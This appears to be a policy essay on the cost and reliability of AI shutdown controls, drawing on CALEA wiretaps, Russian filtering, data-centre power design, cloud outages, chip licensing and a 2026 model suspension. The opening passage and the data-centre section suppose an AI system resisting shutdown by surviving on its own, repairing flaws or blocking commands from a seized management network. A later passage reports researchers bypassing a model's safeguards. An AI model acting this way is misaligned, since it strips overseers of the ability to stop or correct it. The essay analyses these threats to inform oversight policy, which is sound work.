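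But an infected machine was harmless once it lost contact with its operators, while a copy of an AI model can keep working alone. The owners of the infected computers also wanted the software gone, whereas people who run open models have chosen to run them. And the investigators had years to study a program that changed slowly. An AI system trying to survive might repair the flaw during the operation, as the criminals did in 2013.

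### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that process the currency's transactions and earn new coins in return. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China had 46% of the network's computing power in April 2021. In May and June, Chinese authorities ordered miners to close. By early July the network had lost about half its computing power, but it had recovered by December, as miners shipped their machines abroad or companies elsewhere installed new ones. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August.

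The ban did not fully work inside China either. The Cambridge figures show that China's share fell to zero in July and August, then returned to 22% in September. Some miners had probably stayed and hidden their location. Bitcoin kept working throughout because its software makes mining easier when computing power falls.

The lesson for AI is that a large country can remove half of a global system's computing power within weeks, but most of the effect can disappear within months if other countries welcome the machines. Relocating would be harder for AI companies than for miners. A mining machine needs little more than electricity and a slow internet connection, so its owner can put it in a warehouse or a shipping container. Chips for training a leading AI model need fast links to one another and elaborate cooling, and export rules already restrict where the best ones can go. Those obstacles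 matter much less for running copies of a finished model, since a single server can do that almost anywhere with enough power.

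## What it costs to add controls to systems already built

China could order its Bitcoin miners to close, but their machines had no built-in control it could use to stop them once they had left the country. To stop them, China would have had to add one to every machine already sold. Such retrofits are expensive because many owners have to act, and each pays to modify its own equipment while most of the benefit goes to other people. Old equipment also stays in service as long as it earns money, and the control has to work with all of it without breaking anything.

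The price of the equipment may be a small part of the total. Suppose the equipment costs $E$, and staff, maintenance and tests cost $O$ a year. Each year there is a probability $q$ that an intruder or a mistake turns the control against its owner, which causes a loss $L$. The control also costs $F$ a year in lost function, such as slower service or features the owner can no longer offer. Over $T$ years the total is

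$$E+T\,(O+qL+F).$$

A hypothetical control might cost $1 million for equipment, $100,000 a year to run and $200,000 a year in lost function. If it also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, its expected cost over ten years is $9 million. Governments that have tried large retrofits have often budgeted for little beyond the equipment.

### Wiretaps in the telephone network

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 is a good precedent because it required private companies to build a control for the US government into an existing network. Telephone companies were moving to digital technology, and the FBI said this was making wiretaps harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the law was not meant to give the police any new right to listen. It required companies to be able to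 isolate one customer's calls and the numbers dialled, and to deliver both to investigators without alerting the customer or exposing anyone else's calls. A company employee had to take part in each interception.

Most of the work was on switches, the machines that connect calls. Companies had to install new software on them, link them to the police and train staff. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and companies generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment.

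The FBI expected everyone to agree on a technical standard within a year, but the industry didn't publish one until December 1997. The FBI then asked for more capabilities, regulators accepted six of them, and the industry went to court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved the deadline from October 1998 to 2000 and then to 2002, and let hundreds of companies postpone the work further.

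By March 2006, the FBI had spent about $450 million but estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had the software turned on, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). Nearly all the money had gone to manufacturers for software licences, which did not cover the cost of putting the software to use. In late 2003, the FBI had estimated that it might need another $204 million. The Inspector General's office doubted that anybody could work out the cost precisely, and neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many telephone companies there were.

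The costs fell on different people:

| Kind of cost | What happened under CALEA |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The government bought licences for about $450 million; one landline company also reported spending nearly $24,000 a switch, and another over $33,000 |
| Operation | Police paid about $2,200 for a wiretap with the new features, compared with $250 for a traditional one |
| Security | Companies have to protect the interception systems for as long as they exist |
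| Lost function | Programmers worked on wiretaps instead of new features for customers |

The government had trouble telling which bills were fair. It agreed to pay two companies about $2,500 a switch, a tenth of what some others said they had spent, and broke off talks with a company that wanted $170 million. The auditors warned that networks differ too much to compare these costs directly. A government that offers to pay for an AI control should expect similar disputes, since the companies will know much more about the costs than it does.

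The government's offer to pay also caused delay. The law treated old switches as compliant until the government agreed to cover the cost of changing them, so some companies waited. Courts could fine companies up to $10,000 a day, but the FBI never sought a fine because almost every company was protected by the rule on old switches or by an extension.

CALEA worked much better on new equipment. Five landline companies told the auditors that all their newer switches complied, compared with 39% of the older ones. Three mobile companies, which had only newer switches, said all of theirs complied too. Police who had once waited up to several weeks for wiretap data could often get it within a day. The poor results on older landline switches mattered less than the FBI had feared, because 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004 were for portable devices. Congress took back more than $40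 million of the fund in 2007.

Installing wiretap software did not guarantee a working wiretap. In a December 2005 survey described in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), companies reported that 1,530 of their 3,858 switches could not produce a proper interception. On 1,210 of these, or about four-fifths, the software was installed and turned on, but the staff had not learned to use it or the company had otherwise not made it available to the police. H.R. 9917 would allow an AI company to buy a shutdown system and never practise using it, so a shutdown could fail in the same way.

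### The extension to internet calls

CALEA originally excluded internet providers. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband companies and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and all of them had to comply by 14 May 2007. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) says that a single date would avoid distorting competition and stop criminals from moving to networks with later deadlines. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a rule covered some cloud companies a year before others, people with something to hide could use the companies not yet covered.

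One internet telephone company told the auditors that it would pay an outside firm about $100,000 to develop its wiretap system, $14,000 to $15,000 a month to run it, and $2,000 for each interception. The monthly fees alone would exceed the development cost in about seven months.

Some estimates were much larger. Campus Safety Magazine's *FCC* (2006) reported that universities would have to spend $7 billion on equipment, not counting installation and staff, which was 14 times the fund Congress had created for the whole telephone network. But the law exempts private networks, and many universities decided theirs qualified. Early estimates like this can be far too high if they assume the rule will apply to everybody in its strictest form.

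### Salt Typhoon and the cost of keeping a control secure

CALEA's security risks became much clearer in 2024, thirty years after it passed. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-authorised wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). In November, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

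The wiretap systems were probably more a target than a way in. Jacobs, in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*, describes a campaign that exploited flaws in routers and other equipment at the edges of networks, so the hackers might have broken in even if CALEA had never existed. But they would have found less there, because CALEA had led companies to manage their wiretaps from one central place. This let police start a wiretap within a day, but it also meant that an intruder could look for all the wiretaps in that one place.

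The police side of the system is also vulnerable. In March 2026 the FBI confirmed suspicious activity on its networks. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* cites an unnamed source who told CNN that the intrusion had affected systems for managing wiretap and surveillance warrants. A shutdown power over AI would likewise require protecting both the company's switch and the government's means of sending an order.

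*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a June 2022 study for CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecoms networks. CISA kept the study from the public for four years, during which the Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least nine large providers.

The government has still not settled who must pay for better protection. According to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), the FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges companies to secure both their network equipment and the way they manage their networks. Under a new chairman, the commission revoked the ruling that November by two votes to one. The majority argued that fixed rules would fall behind the attackers' methods and preferred voluntary measures. Phone companies supported the decision, saying the rules would have diverted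 security staff to paperwork. That may be true, but a company that bears only part of the harm from a breach will probably spend too little on preventing one. Any law that requires a shutdown system should therefore specify who has to secure it and how somebody will check.

### Russia's blocks and filters

Russia first tried to control the internet without much new equipment. In April 2018 a court ordered internet providers to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, sent providers a list of Telegram's internet addresses. Telegram moved to addresses rented from Amazon and Google and sent the new addresses to its users' apps. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses, more than 18 million at one point. The blocks disrupted online shops, games and some of Google's own services,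 but most Russian users could still reach Telegram. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

The block required little from the government but disrupted unrelated businesses. The block failed because an address identifies a machine, not what the machine is doing. An order to block a rogue AI's addresses would have the same problem if the AI ran on rented cloud machines and could move between them.

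A Russian law that took effect in November 2019 required internet providers to install filtering equipment. It inspects the traffic itself to identify which service it belongs to, and Roskomnadzor can change the equipment's settings remotely without asking the provider. The state supplied the equipment, with a budget of about 30 billion roubles (some $460 million at the time), which avoided the long arguments over reimbursement seen under CALEA. But an expert group advising the government had warned that if the equipment caused failures, compensating providers could cost up to 134 billion roubles a year, more than four times that budget.

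In the filters' first big test, in March 2021, Roskomnadzor used them to slow down Twitter, including "t.co", the domain Twitter uses for short links. The rule matched every domain name containing that string, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com by mistake. Engineers soon corrected it. By 2022 researchers led by Diwen Xue of the University of Michigan had found the filtering devices in more than 600 Russian networks, mostly close to the users.

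The filters have since become much more effective. Roskomnadzor made YouTube almost unusable on many connections in 2024, and in August 2025 it restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp without blocking text messages. It could not have been so precise in 2018. But many Russians still get around the filters with virtual private networks, which disguise their traffic. In a 2025 poll by Russia's Levada Center, about a third of respondents said they used one at least sometimes. In 2024 the government planned to spend another 59 billion roubles, about twice the original budget, on improving the equipment by 2030, with a target of blocking 96% of these networks. The additional spending suggests that controls need continual improvement when people adapt to them.

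Even with the filters in place, Russian officials repeatedly turned off mobile internet across whole regions from May 2025, saying this would hinder Ukrainian drones. Russia has more power over its internet providers than most democracies have over theirs, yet it still took about five years after the law to effectively block a service as large as YouTube. Filtering AI would be harder, because YouTube's owner was not trying to hide its traffic, and ordinary users often give up on a service that is too slow, whereas an AI agent can keep trying.

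### Signed routes and names

The security standards for routing and naming show what happens when nobody forces owners to act. Engineers published BGPsec, the standard for signing routes, in 2017, and almost no network uses it for live traffic. The extra work for routers is one reason. Another is that BGPsec gives early adopters very little, since it protects a route fully only if every network along the way takes part. If a share $a$ of networks have adopted it, and a route crosses four of them chosen independently, the chance of full protection is

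$$a^4.$$

This is one in 10,000 when 10% of networks have adopted BGPsec, and only 6% when half have. The first few thousand networks would therefore pay for new equipment and get almost no benefit until many others adopted BGPsec too.

Signed authorisations, which now cover about 60% of announced address blocks, have done much better, and most networks adopted them without a legal requirement. Signing makes a network's addresses harder to hijack as soon as a few large carriers check the signatures, so the network does not have to wait for everyone else.

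DNSSEC, which signs domain names, falls somewhere between the two. Engineers signed the root in 2010, and nearly all the endings below it, such as .com, now have signatures. But only around one in twenty .com names is signed, and only about a third of internet users worldwide rely on servers that check signatures. The owner of a name has to manage keys and replace them correctly, and a mistake can make the site unreachable for everyone whose server checks. Most visitors to Slack, a workplace messaging service, would not have noticed that it lacked DNSSEC, but a failed attempt to add it in September 2021 left some customers unable to reach the service for up to a day.

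Small incentives can greatly increase the number of signed domain names. The organisation that runs the Dutch ending, ".nl", gave a discount on signed names, and more than half of all ".nl" names are now signed. In 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to sign their ".gov" names, and most did. Both measures cost far less than CALEA's $500 million, because the changes were mostly in software and the companies that manage names could make them for thousands of customers at once.

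An AI company benefits directly from being able to stop its own agents, as OpenAI did when it built Control Room, so this part of a kill switch may spread without a law requiring it. The company benefits much less from a channel that lets a government demand a shutdown, or from equipment that protects bystanders. Those parts resemble BGPsec and will probably need a mandate or a payment.

### Data centres built to survive a power cut

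People often suggest stopping an AI system by cutting off its electricity. Data-centre engineers have spent decades making sure that this doesn't work. In a well-protected site, each server has two power supplies, which draw on separate sets of cables and equipment. If the outside supply fails, three things happen:

1. Batteries take over at once and carry the load for several minutes.
2. Diesel generators start within seconds and usually take over from the batteries within about a minute.
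3. The generators run on stored fuel, often enough for a day or two, and tankers can bring more.

Ordering the electricity company to cut the power would therefore leave the AI running, possibly for days. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires very large users of electricity, mainly data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid reduce their supply in an emergency. Some people call this a kill switch, but a data centre with enough generators can keep computing. The requirement applies only to sites that connect to the grid after 2025, so existing sites don't need a retrofit.

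To work, a shutdown control has to act between the generators and the servers. It must cut both sets of power cables, because either can keep a server running, and it must stop the automatic equipment from restoring power. It should leave cooling, fire protection and door locks working, and it should be able to turn off one customer's machines without stopping everyone else's, which may require new switches on individual rows or racks. Where customers bring their own servers, the operator may control nothing inside them and may only be able to cut their power.

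A company could do most of this more cheaply, without changing the wiring. Servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets their owner turn them on and off remotely, so the company could stop thousands of machines that way. But an AI system that had taken over the company's management network might block the command or turn the machines back on. Switches in the power system are a backup for that case, and a person at the site needs to be able to operate them by hand. The channel that carries the government's order also has to work when the ordinary network doesn't, and staff need a way to confirm that the order is genuine.

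Some computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button for firefighters. Many designers leave it out where the electrical code allows, because people press it by accident. A remote version would add the risk that someone in another country triggers it.

The British amendments would require shutdown equipment and regular exercises. Backbench amendments don't need an official cost estimate, and Computer Weekly's report on the original version gives no figure. We can still estimate the cost of an exercise from the computing time lost. At $2 an hour for each chip, stopping a whole site with the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips, such as New Carlisle, would cost $1.4 million an hour, or $4.2 million for a three-hour exercise. Stopping 1% of the site for three hours would cost $42,000, so operators could afford to test small parts often. They would still need an occasional larger test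 to find faults in the equipment that the parts share.

Large tests could also affect the electricity grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. A sudden shutdown of one or two of the largest AI sites would have a similar effect. This might be acceptable in an emergency, but a control that reduced the load over several minutes would be safer.

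The bill that these amendments would change pushes operators towards more redundancy. Mondaq advises data centres to prepare for it by duplicating power and cooling and rehearsing their backups. It also advises operators to work out in advance what they can isolate and how quickly. A company needs the same information to shut down one AI system without shutting down the whole data centre, so redundancy and the ability to shut systems down conflict less than they seem to.

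The bill applies to data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten if a company uses the site only for itself. If the shutdown duty followed the same limits, a company's own nine-megawatt site would be exempt. That site could run about 900 copies of a trillion-parameter open model, at about ten kilowatts for each eight-chip server. Lowering the limit would cover more copies, but many small businesses would have to pay for equipment they would almost certainly never use.

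### Replacing chips instead of changing them

Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so a government could require a control in new ones and wait for the old ones to matter less. CALEA succeeded in much this way. Suppose that installed AI computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, every new chip carries the control, and nobody scraps the old ones. After $t$ years, chips without the control provide a share

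$$g^{-t}$$

of all computing power. In the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, $g$ is about 3.2. The table also shows a slower rate, in case growth falls short.

| Years since the rule began | Share without the control if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year | Share if it grows 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |

A few years is much faster than CALEA, which still hadn't reached most landline switches after a decade. But the falling share of chips without the control can be misleading, because the old chips are all still there. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s without the control when the rule began, it would still have them three years later, enough to run 625,000 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. Replacement therefore works much better against a developer who wants to train the world's largest model than against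 someone who wants to run a few thousand copies of an existing one.

The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer complies. If a share $u$ of new computing power comes from chips without the control, for example because they are made in a country that rejects the rule, the uncontrolled share after $t$ years is

$$u+(1-u)\,g^{-t}.$$

If $u$ is 10% and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the uncontrolled share would be 16% after three years instead of 6%, and it would never fall below 10%. The absolute amount of uncontrolled computing power would grow every year.

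Delay does even more damage. CALEA's industry standard came just over three years after the law passed. If an AI control took as long, uncontrolled computing power would grow about 16-fold at the slower rate and about 32-fold at the faster one. This is a strong reason to start with a simple control that engineers can finish soon, as long as it is secure enough not to create a worse problem. It is also a reason to design and test the control before deciding whether to make it compulsory.

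Manufacturers might be able to add controls to some existing chips by updating their built-in software. This would be far cheaper than replacing the chips, but owners can refuse the update, and older chips may lack a protected place to store the secret key that a licence needs. A government could make the update a condition of technical support, which large cloud companies would find hard to give up, but smugglers already manage without that support.

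Unlike old telephone switches, old chips are also easy to sell. Large cloud companies generally expect to use their servers for five or six years, and may then sell them to smaller buyers in other countries. Chips without the control would gradually move away from the owners a government can reach most easily. The government could offer to buy them instead. At $10,000 each, ten million chips would cost $100 billion, or 200 times the CALEA fund. The price would fall as the chips aged, but buyers who specifically wanted chips without the control might outbid the government.

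## Whether a switch makes the systems around it less reliable

Some buyers would pay extra for chips without a kill switch even if they had nothing to hide, because a switch can stop a system that ought to be running. Somebody may trigger it by accident. An intruder may get into it, as the Salt Typhoon hackers got into the wiretap systems, or a government may use it to win an unrelated dispute. Even a justified shutdown can take away something that people depend on. The longest record of accidental shutdowns comes from the red emergency power-off buttons on the walls of computer rooms.

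### The emergency power-off button

An emergency power-off button lets firefighters cut the electricity to a computer room before they go in with hoses. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) traces the button to a fire at the Pentagon in 1959, which burned for more than five hours in a room that was full of magnetic tape and had no sprinklers. Congress then asked the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the US electrical code, to write rules for computer rooms.

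The resulting Article 645 of the code called for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room and its dedicated cooling. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, the controls had to be within easy reach at the main exits. This helped firefighters find them, but it also put them within reach of anyone else using the door.

Tom Roberts ran a new data centre for a healthcare company in Michigan. On Easter Sunday 2003, just as clinical software was coming online, an accidental activation of the shutdown button took the data centre down. The local fire marshal let Roberts bypass the button so that it would work only after staff enabled it. But the building plans contained a mistake, and the circuit had a loop Roberts didn't know about, so the bypass failed. In 2008 the button shut down the data centre again.

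Data-centre managers began campaigning for a change in 2007, and the 2011 code gave them most of what they wanted. Owners could agree with the local authorities on a safer place for the button, such as a locked room that firefighters could enter. Owners who met stricter conditions could leave it out, as long as firefighters had another way to cut the power, such as through a trained supervisor on duty day and night. TechTarget reports that firefighters gave up the button by the door reluctantly, because they saw it as a life-saving measure.

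The new rules kept the ability to cut the power but changed who had access to it. An AI shutdown control could follow the same principle, though a supervisor who has to be present might be asleep or unreachable when the control is needed.

Many owners had misunderstood the original rule. As Donelan, a network engineer, explains in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (2021), owners need the button only if they use wiring methods that Article 645 allows but the rest of the code forbids. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* likewise describes the wiring rules for these rooms as much more relaxed. Donelan says that data centres without the button also seemed more reliable, but gives no figures. A law on AI could offer a similar choice, letting a hospital that can't risk an accidental shutdown pay for some other safeguard instead.

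Donelan was writing after an accident on the New York subway. Newsday reported that the subway's control centre lost power on the evening of 29 August 2021, stranding more than 600 riders on 80 trains, about half the trains running at the time. Some riders walked out along the tracks, so crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume. WSP's engineering review, *New York City Transit Rail Control Center Power Outage Issue* (2021), concluded that somebody had most likely pressed an emergency power-off button that lacked its protective cover.

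Recovery took more than two hours after the button was pressed. Staff needed 84 minutes to reset the breakers and another 45 to restore every system, according to Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. Investigators blamed poor organisation and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the building's power.

Recovery time matters as much as the number of accidents. If a switch fires by mistake $\lambda$ times a year and each recovery takes a time $R$, it causes an average yearly downtime of

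$$\lambda R.$$

If someone set off the switch by accident once every ten years, and recovery took 129 minutes as it did on the subway, the switch would cause about 13 minutes of downtime a year. Three redundant copies that were each available 99% of the time would all be down together for only half a minute a year. The switch would therefore cause about 25 times as much downtime as everything else that could stop the service.

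The British amendments would make $R$ longer by requiring a report and preventive measures before a restart. This delay is reasonable after a real emergency but would prolong the harm from a mistaken order, so the rules should let officials cancel a mistaken order immediately.

### Five outages and the parts they shared

Accidents can also stop systems that have no kill switch. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of its usual number of Windows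 machines were back online.

The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 began in software designed to be redundant. As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains, one program draws up plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. Three independent copies of a second program then write those plans into DNS. The failure had four steps:

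1. One copy ran into delays while applying an old plan.
2. Another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the service without any addresses.

None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. A single copy couldn't have failed this way, because the fault arose from two copies interfering with each other.

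Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other services took until the next afternoon to recover. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) measured the outage from outside at over 15 hours and named Slack and Snapchat among the affected services. British government websites also had trouble, according to Kurdistan24's *Internet services cut for hours by Amazon cloud outage*. Amazon did not publish a count of the people affected. Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received more than 17 million reports, many of which may have come from the same people.

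Microsoft had a longer outage on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect had existed since July but caused no trouble until three things happened together: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American demand was at its peak. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the Teams traffic had moved because of a routine measure meant to improve resilience.

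The failure then spread through the system that was supposed to contain it. When servers stop responding, the others take over their work. If a fraction $f$ of equal servers is out, each remaining server carries

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its normal load. With 14% of the servers out, as at the start, the load on the rest was 16% higher. By the time 80% had failed, it would have been five times the normal load. Servers that engineers restarted also failed again under the waiting traffic. Each one needed five steps to recover, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

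Microsoft has not said how many people lost their email. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites reports from 74 countries and territories. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. It also cites an estimate of $7 billion in economic losses. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses, so insurers would bear only a small part of the total. If a government mistakenly caused a shutdown of the same size, most victims would have to cover their own losses unless the law provided compensation.

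*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes two smaller failures that are closer to what an AI kill switch would do. In February 2026, a Cloudflare program for removing unused address blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove them all. It withdrew about 1,100 customer blocks, which made those customers' services unreachable over the internet. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power to a Google data centre in London, and a mistake in a power controller's logic contributed to the outage that followed. A physical control for shutting down AI would sit in the same part of the power system, so it would add another chance of such a mistake.

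| Outage | Shared component | Known scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One update file | 8.5 million computers | About ten days for 99% |
| AWS, October 2025 | Automated management of DNS records | More than 17 million user reports | About 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A clean-up program | 1,100 address blocks | About six hours |
| Google London, October 2026 | Power equipment at one data centre | 38 cloud services | About six hours |
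| Microsoft, November 2026 | Gateway servers with the same defect | Users in 74 countries and territories | 23 hours and 50 minutes |

### Two readings of the outages

Opponents of a central switch can point out that the stoppages in these cases were accidental. In most of them, a fault in one company's software affected customers who had never heard of the component. A deliberate shutdown system would need the same reach, and it would have to work under pressure despite being rarely used or practised.

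Supporters can reply that companies can already stop large parts of the internet by accident. CrowdStrike could disable millions of computers in little over an hour, and Cloudflare could remove a thousand networks' addresses. Even DNS, which thousands of organisations operate, has points where one fault can disrupt many users. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) lists faulty DNSSEC signatures in Germany among the disruptions of that spring. A switch that uses the same channels might therefore add little risk of its own, and the company would at least have designed it to shut systems down.

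Both readings are partly right. The outages show that these companies have power over customers who rely on them and aren't trying to escape, but they are much weaker evidence of power over an AI system that is trying to. The owner of a computer can remove CrowdStrike's software, and a program that stores numeric addresses can ignore a fault in DNS. The existing control points would therefore be more useful for stopping a faulty service than for stopping an adversary, and an accident at one of them would hurt ordinary customers in either case.

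A switch can also make a service more reliable if it turns off something the service can run without. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks kept removing working servers from use because the checks were failing. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the capacity came back. Afterwards, Amazon disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Both actions were kill switches for automation, and they shortened or prevented outages.

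The repairs companies promised suggest how to build a safer shutdown control. AWS is limiting how much capacity a health check can remove at once. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft will divide its gateway capacity into smaller zones. An equivalent AI switch would reject any command that doesn't name a target, and would work in stages. It might stop 1% of the copies, wait ten minutes, stop 10%, wait another ten minutes, and then stop the rest.

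Waiting those 20 minutes does more harm in some emergencies than in others. A system that doubled its copies every day would have about 1% more of them by the end, which is worth accepting to catch a mistaken command. A system that doubled them every ten minutes would have four times as many. An operator should therefore be able to skip the stages, perhaps with a second person's approval.

### What the AWS failure suggests about chip licences

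The slowest part of the AWS recovery involved server leases, which are much like chip operating licences. A lease is a temporary permission that Amazon's management system has to keep renewing for each physical server. When the database failed, renewals stopped and the leases began to expire. Customers' machines that were already running kept running, but Amazon couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

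Once the database returned, so many servers needed leases at once that their requests expired before the system could finish them. The system then queued the same work again and made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and every server had a lease again about three hours after the database recovered.

A licensing body for AI chips could have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that $N$ chips have all lost their licences, the body can issue $r$ new ones an hour, and each lasts for a time $L$. The first chips will need another renewal before the last ones have received anything if

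$$\frac{N}{r}>L.$$

If the body can issue 300,000 licences an hour, it needs 33 hours to license ten million chips. One-day licences would expire faster than the body could replace them, while 30-day licences would cause no difficulty. Short licences would also make it harder to recover from an accidental shutdown.

The consequences would be worse than at Amazon, because an expired chip licence would stop a running machine, whereas Amazon's expired leases did not. The licensing body would need enough capacity to renew every chip's licence quickly, and a way to issue longer temporary licences after a failure. It would have to protect the ability to issue these longer licences very carefully, since anyone who stole it could keep a dangerous system running.

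### Customers whose suppliers cut them off

Foreign customers worry about deliberate cut-offs as well as accidents. In the best-known case, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed this implication, saying that the company had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two versions could both be true if Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect him, which matters because a court that chose to protect its own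 service is in a different position from one whose supplier acted against it.

A later, clearer case came in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi and had its services back within about ten days. The case showed that an Indian customer of an American company had to consider both American and European policy.

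In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people who objected to Khan's treatment would approve of that decision. But Microsoft used much the same power in all these cases, and a customer choosing a supplier can't be sure that the supplier will never use it against them.

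Customers have begun to act on this risk. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Such a change often just gives the switch to a local supplier, because a local cloud company can also close an account and a local court can order it to. To escape a supplier's switch entirely, customers have to run the software, or an open-weight model, on their own machines.

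A switch can therefore lose its reach through use. If 5% of the remaining customers move out of reach each time somebody uses it, the share still within reach after $k$ uses is

$$0.95^k,$$

or about 60% after ten. The customers who leave first probably include those with the most to fear from an order, for good reasons or bad. A government that wants its switch to work in a real emergency should avoid spending it on minor disputes.

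### The suspensions of 2026

The first large test of these fears with an AI model began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Department of Commerce's export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was narrower than the shutdown Lieu's office describes. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order restricted access by foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time.

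Willison (2026) had written a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program received its last reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and at 6:59 it received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's earlier model, so most users lost the newer model's improvements but still had a capable AI system. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

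The small group of trusted partners using Mythos 5 lost more than other organisations. The model had fewer safeguards, and they were using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. The National Security Agency reportedly lost access too, and Indian companies lost theirs days after Anthropic had added them to the programme, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. Opus 4.8 was a weaker substitute for this work. From 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

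It isn't clear that the suspension made anyone safer. The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, which no order can recall because its weights are public.

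Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what was in the report. Fable 5 might have done more with further prompting. Pausing for a few days to find out would be easy to defend, but 18 days is harder to justify if most of the ability was already available elsewhere. The filter Anthropic added in response blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

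An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration made the order look worse. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and calling it a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge blocked those restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. There is no public evidence that the June order was retaliation, and officials cited a specific security report. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was, because export law did not require the government to publish its evidence. A shutdown law that required the government to publish its reasons would protect both honest officials and unpopular companies.

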